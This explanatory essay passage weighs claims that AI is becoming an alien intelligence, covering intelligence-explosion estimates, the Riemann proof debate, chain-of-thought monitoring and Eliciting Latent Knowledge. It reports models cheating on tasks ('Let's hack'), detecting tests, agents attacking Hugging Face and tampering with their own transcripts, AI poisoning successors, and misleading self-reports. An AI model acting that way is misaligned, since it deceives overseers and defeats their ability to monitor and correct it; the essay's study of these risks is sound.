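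A general factor across models does not show that they have the same kind of general intelligence as people. Models with more parameters and more training data tend to do better at nearly everything, which would create a general factor whatever the models were like inside. Many models on public leaderboards are also variants of a few base models, so 591 models give far less independent evidence than 591 people. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or learned achievement.

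A general factor also describes differences within a group, not between groups. Suppose one person scores 90 on planning and 10 on mental arithmetic, and another scores 95 and 20. One model scores 20 and 90, and another scores 30 and 95. In each group, whoever is better at one task is better at the other, yet the two groups have opposite strengths. Finding a general factor in both groups doesn't show whether their intelligence has the same form. Researchers would have to check whether the same items are hard for people and models, as Geirhos and colleagues did with pictures.

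### Why the mix keeps changing

Biologists can reasonably call an octopus's intelligence a different form from ours because its mix of abilities is broad and lasts from one generation to the next. Language models also have a broad mix, but their weaknesses keep changing. Developers test models on tasks that people care about and train the next model to avoid the failures they find. This gradually removes weaknesses that people don't share, but it gives developers no reason to remove strengths that people lack.

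If that continues, machines' current mix of strengths and gaps will be temporary. They will be able to do most of what people do and some things people can't, so the case for a new form of intelligence will depend on those extra abilities. Exact copying is already one of them, and better training won't remove it. But copying changes what a group of machines can do more than how each machine thinks.

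## What experts warn about future departures from human thinking

Many AI researchers expect future machines to differ from people much more than today's do. Reports of their warnings often merge three separate claims:

- Machines will do what people do, but far better.
- Machines will think in ways that people can't.
- People will no longer be able to read machines' reasoning.

Superhuman performance, unreadable reasoning and nonhuman methods could each occur without the others. A million tireless copies of one good researcher could outdo every laboratory in the world while thinking exactly as that researcher does. A machine could reason in an ordinary way but write its reasoning in a code nobody can read. The network that adds numbers using waves has a method that people don't use, yet researchers can follow it completely.

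In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) combines the claim that AI will surpass human abilities with the claim that people won't be able to understand it. He writes that superintelligent systems could work hundreds of times faster than people and hold far more information at once, and asks how anyone could control something "that we can neither understand nor predict". But speed alone doesn't make a machine incomprehensible, because people can later study what it did. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also makes both claims. He expects future systems to be "much smarter and harder to understand", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

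Geoffrey Hinton, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warn mainly about machines becoming far more capable than humans. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes all three claims in *An Alien Mind* (2026) and gives a separate reason for each, so they can be judged one at a time.

### Machines that improve machines

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965. He defined such a machine as one that can "surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was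 docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time. A machine that designs computers better than any individual may still do so less well than an industry employing thousands of engineers, so the intelligence explosion might require more ability than his definition does.

The fullest recent version of the argument is Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), whose 22 authors include Hinton, Pachocki, Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They argue that AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. They focus on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while new chips take years to design and manufacture.

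If models reached expert level without costing more to run, OpenAI could operate the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues put the range at 2 million to 200 million. The 20 million figure comes from dividing the roughly 10 trillion tokens OpenAI can generate in a day by the roughly half a million tokens models use on a task that takes a researcher one working day.

Whether progress would speed up depends on two opposing effects. Better software supplies more automated researchers, but it also leaves the easy improvements behind. Chan and colleagues assume full automation and leave out shortages of computing power and data, which gives:

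growth rate of software quality = c × A^(λ − β)

- A is the quality of the software, which they assume is proportional to the size of the automated workforce.
- λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress.
- β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.
- c is a constant.

If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 months and the ninth about two weeks. After roughly 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

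These estimates are very uncertain. Progress speeds up only if the ratio λ ÷ β is above 1, but the 90 per cent range extends below 1 in two of the three research areas, and as low as 0.38 in one of them. The estimates also come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some of the gains credited to better software may have come from bigger computers, in which case the true ratio is lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make the ratio higher.

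The formula also leaves out delays. A large training run can take three months or more, so a doubling in two weeks would have to come mostly from improving existing models. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) emphasises the time needed for one cycle of the feedback loop. It finds that the most extreme kind of runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

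*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points to another limit. Making automated research cheaper helps less and less if machines still can't do some of the work. If people had to do a tenth of it, even infinitely fast machines could make research only ten times as fast. The paper adds that researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of AI research is automated.

Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that leading developers believed machines were beginning to accelerate their own evolution. Developers can see evidence that outsiders can't, but they also benefit when people believe their products are that powerful. Chan and colleagues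 conclude that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is less convinced. In September 2026 he asked where the intelligence explosion was, and he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks experienced people can complete in hours or days.

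The calculation does not require machines to think differently from people. It measures them as a number of human researchers, so it describes the speed and collective forms of Bostrom's superintelligence. But Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius. If so, improving the quality of machines' thinking would matter more than the formula allows.

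### What the Riemann proof says about greater ability

In November, Wang used the Riemann proof to argue that superintelligence was arriving. According to Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, he reasoned that AI research requires much less intellect than the Riemann hypothesis, so models will be intelligent enough to automate that research. He wrote that the remaining obstacles to models greatly surpassing people in every field are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

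This argument assumes that anyone who can solve hard intellectual problems can also solve all the easier ones. Models have not developed that way. In July they were solving research problems in mathematics while failing simple games. A mathematician also chose the direction of the Riemann proof. The argument also leaves out experimentation, which is a large omission because slow experiments could prevent an intelligence explosion.

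*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Yudkowsky's warning that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which includes making better AI. He compares the proof to "a million tons of 15% enriched uranium", which is below weapons grade but comes from a process that might later produce weapons-grade uranium.

His argument is strongest for tasks with quick, reliable tests, such as making a program run faster. Lean can check a proof definitively, but a small experiment with a new way to train AI may not predict what happens in a model thousands of times larger, and a full-size experiment is slow and expensive. Understanding AI notes that the mathematics needed to improve models seems similar to the kind they now excel at, but that nobody knows whether the proof is a sign of faster progress to come.

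Several researchers doubt that success in mathematics will spread so easily. In September, before the Riemann proof, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that current systems were "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans". Yann LeCun has long argued that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they learn too little from text about how the physical world works. The Riemann proof shows that a system built on a language model can help produce work of the highest intellectual difficulty without first acquiring the common sense he considers essential, but it doesn't refute him, because number theory requires no knowledge of the physical world.

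The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that comparing machines with unaided people is misleading, because people have always extended their abilities with tools, now including AI. They expected machines to far outperform trained people with such tools on few practical tasks. The Riemann proof, a joint effort, fits this view fairly well, but the unit distance counterexample fits it less well because a model found it largely alone. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that mathematics resembles chess, where they had already accepted that machines had far surpassed people.

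They also expect AI to change the world slowly, because organisations take years to adopt new technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues instead that automated research would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Chan and colleagues allow for both possibilities. Even machines better than people at everything would have to wait for experiments, materials and regulators.

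The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, came out before the autumn's proofs. It says progress could plausibly slow or level off by 2030, continue at about its recent pace, or accelerate sharply if AI speeds up AI research. Fortune (2026) reports that Hinton expects AI to close the gap to Einstein within about 20 years, though perhaps not in the next few. According to Common Dreams, he has also said that the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act.

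Current evidence supports the claim of far greater ability in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, in programming, where computers can check much of the work. For the claim to hold in every field, either the same training must work without quick tests or automated AI research must find something better, and neither has happened yet.

### Why machines might stop thinking as people do

Pachocki writes that the intelligence produced by current training is "not directly comparable to human intelligence". It comes from a different process, so he thinks people can't assume a machine will apply human principles to new situations as a person would. He and other researchers have proposed several causes that could widen the difference.

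Reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome could lead models away from human ways of thinking. If an unfamiliar way of reasoning succeeds more often than the one a model picked up from human text, training strengthens the unfamiliar one. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that language models used to learn almost entirely from material that people had written or judged. As developers do more training on outcomes, that human influence shrinks.

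But removing the pressure to think like a person doesn't create pressure to think differently. AlphaZero learned chess without human examples and still arrived at many familiar concepts. In most of the experiments on reinforcement learning, models stayed close to solutions they could already produce. If that holds for the largest models, their reasoning will move away from human reasoning slowly. It may not hold, because their makers train them for much longer than the models in those experiments.

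Automating AI research could also lead models to think less like humans. People now decide how to build a model, what to train it on and which peculiarities to remove. DeepSeek, for instance, accepted slightly worse results to make R1 reason in one language. An AI system told only to raise test scores would have no reason to make that choice. It might also write its successor's training exercises, so small departures from human reasoning could add up over several generations.

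Chan and colleagues warn that people could lose the expertise to notice such problems if they take less part in the research. They also warn that an AI system with harmful aims could "poison" the development of its successors. Subliminal learning shows on a small scale that a model can pass on a trait through data that looks harmless, though the effect may be fragile.

Models designed by AI could also remain quite human. Automated researchers were trained on human papers, and the models they design would probably still start their training on human text. Developers could make readable reasoning one of the design goals. Nobody can check this yet, because no one has reported a leading model that AI designed with little human direction.

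The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a different view of what makes the models unlike people. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* (June 2025), he argued that neural networks still perform worse as problems become less familiar, and approvingly quoted a description of language models as "decent solvers of already solved problems". He also defended a study in which reasoning models failed at moderately complex versions of simple puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, which conventional programs solved in the 1950s.

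That description was easier to defend in 2025. That October, an OpenAI researcher announced that GPT-5 had "found" solutions to several Erdős problems. Marcus recounts in *Erdosgate* that it had found them in the existing literature. Models have since solved Erdős problems that nobody had solved before, so the description is no longer true. Marcus's more careful point, that reliability falls on unfamiliar material, may still be right. Claude Opus 5's weak result on a game with an unusual combination of rules is consistent with it.

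If Marcus is right about reliability, that would weaken the claim that machines will soon outdo people at everything. But it would support the view that machines work differently from people, even if the difference is that they do worse, since people can usually follow the rules of a simple puzzle even when it looks unfamiliar.

The proposed causes are good reasons to watch future models for a general way of thinking that people can't follow, but researchers have not found one in today's models.

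### Reading a model's chain of thought

A limitation in the design of language models provides the best opportunity to watch them reason. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks that pass information through a fixed series of layers for each token. That information can't return from a later layer to an earlier one unless the model writes a token and reads it back.

A model with 100 layers can perform at most 100 calculation steps in a row before it has to write something. If it writes 1,000 tokens, it can perform up to 100,000 steps in a row. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently hard problems. They add that people can normally understand this text because the model learned to write from people.

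Developers can look for dangerous plans in a model's chain of thought. A second program, called a monitor, reads it and flags anything suspicious for them to block or review. Models have written things like "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. The chain of thought can also show that a model has detected it is being tested, which may change how it behaves.

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommend this monitoring but stress its limits. A model may carry out some harmful actions without much reasoning. It may also write harmless-looking text while the important part of its reasoning stays in its internal representations. Monitoring also requires an unaltered record. Chan and colleagues report that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

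Training can make a model's chain of thought less useful. If developers reward only results, the wording may drift from ordinary language, as it already has in some models. If they penalise suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out while following the same plan. Even rewarding polite final answers can affect the chain of thought, because the same network writes both.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring its models' chains of thought is diminishing.

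New designs could let models reason without text. In latent reasoning, a model feeds its internal numbers back into itself instead of turning them into a word first. This appeals to developers because the numbers can hold far more information than a word. A token chosen from 100,000 possible tokens carries at most about 17 bits, while a list of 10,000 numbers with 16 bits each can hold up to 160,000. The model could keep several possibilities open instead of having to choose one, but a person looking at its reasoning would see only numbers.

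A looped transformer runs information through the same layers several times before it writes a token. If it used 100 layers four times, it could perform 400 layers of calculation without writing anything. After reports that OpenAI's Astra used this technique, Fortune (2026) reported alarm among safety experts. They were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

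LeCun, who doubts language models, favours systems that would predict and plan with internal representations of the world instead of text. If he is right that such systems will overtake language models, developers will have to monitor machines that never wrote out their reasoning.

People may still be able to read some of this reasoning with tools. Anthropic's researchers detected calculation steps inside Claude that never appeared in its text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using a language model to score how readable a chain of thought is and how much of the necessary reasoning it includes. It also suggests that AI monitors might understand text that people can't. Developers would then depend on one AI system to explain another, and they would need a reason to trust the explanation.

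There is more direct evidence that machines' reasoning is becoming harder to read than that their thinking is changing in general, since a leading developer already reports that its monitoring is becoming less reliable. But hard-to-read reasoning is only weak evidence that the reasoning differs from human reasoning. Nobody can read a person's thoughts in any detail from a brain scan either, and people who think without speaking don't have a different form of intelligence.

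### Asking a machine what it knows

If people can't read a machine's reasoning, they could train it to answer questions about what it has worked out. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explain why its answers might still mislead them.

They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor works out what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. To do this well, it has to keep track of what is really happening in the vault. The owners want to know whether the diamond is safe, so they train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal representations. They reward it when its answers match what people conclude after carefully studying the footage.

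Two very different reporters could earn full marks. A **direct translator** finds out what the predictor has represented about the diamond and puts it into words. A **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that answer. They disagree only when the footage fools people, for example because a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera:

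| What happened | What the footage shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it openly | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief took it and deceived the camera | A diamond | No | Yes |

The owners can't include the last case in the training with the correct answer, because they don't know it. If they used the answer they believe, they would mark the direct translator's true answer wrong.

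Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways to favour the direct translator, and could describe a situation in which each might fail. One idea is to reward the reporter for using little computation, since simulating a person's reasoning takes a lot. But if the predictor represents the world through concepts very different from ours, translating them could take even more, and the reward would then favour the human simulator. A machine that thinks in an unfamiliar way would therefore be harder to question as well as harder to interpret.

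The problem can also arise without foreign concepts, whenever a machine has information that the people training it can't check. Claude's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by the method taught in school is a mild example of this kind of failure.

The thought experiment describes a possible worst case and doesn't show that any particular model already works as a human simulator. Christiano long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. But in September 2026 he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

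Mathematicians could avoid the problem with the Riemann proof because Lean checked the argument, so nobody had to ask Claude whether it was true. Few other questions have answers that can be checked this way. If a machine recommended an economic policy or a design for its own successor, people might have to rely on its account of the likely consequences, and it might give a reassuring answer only because it had predicted what would reassure them.
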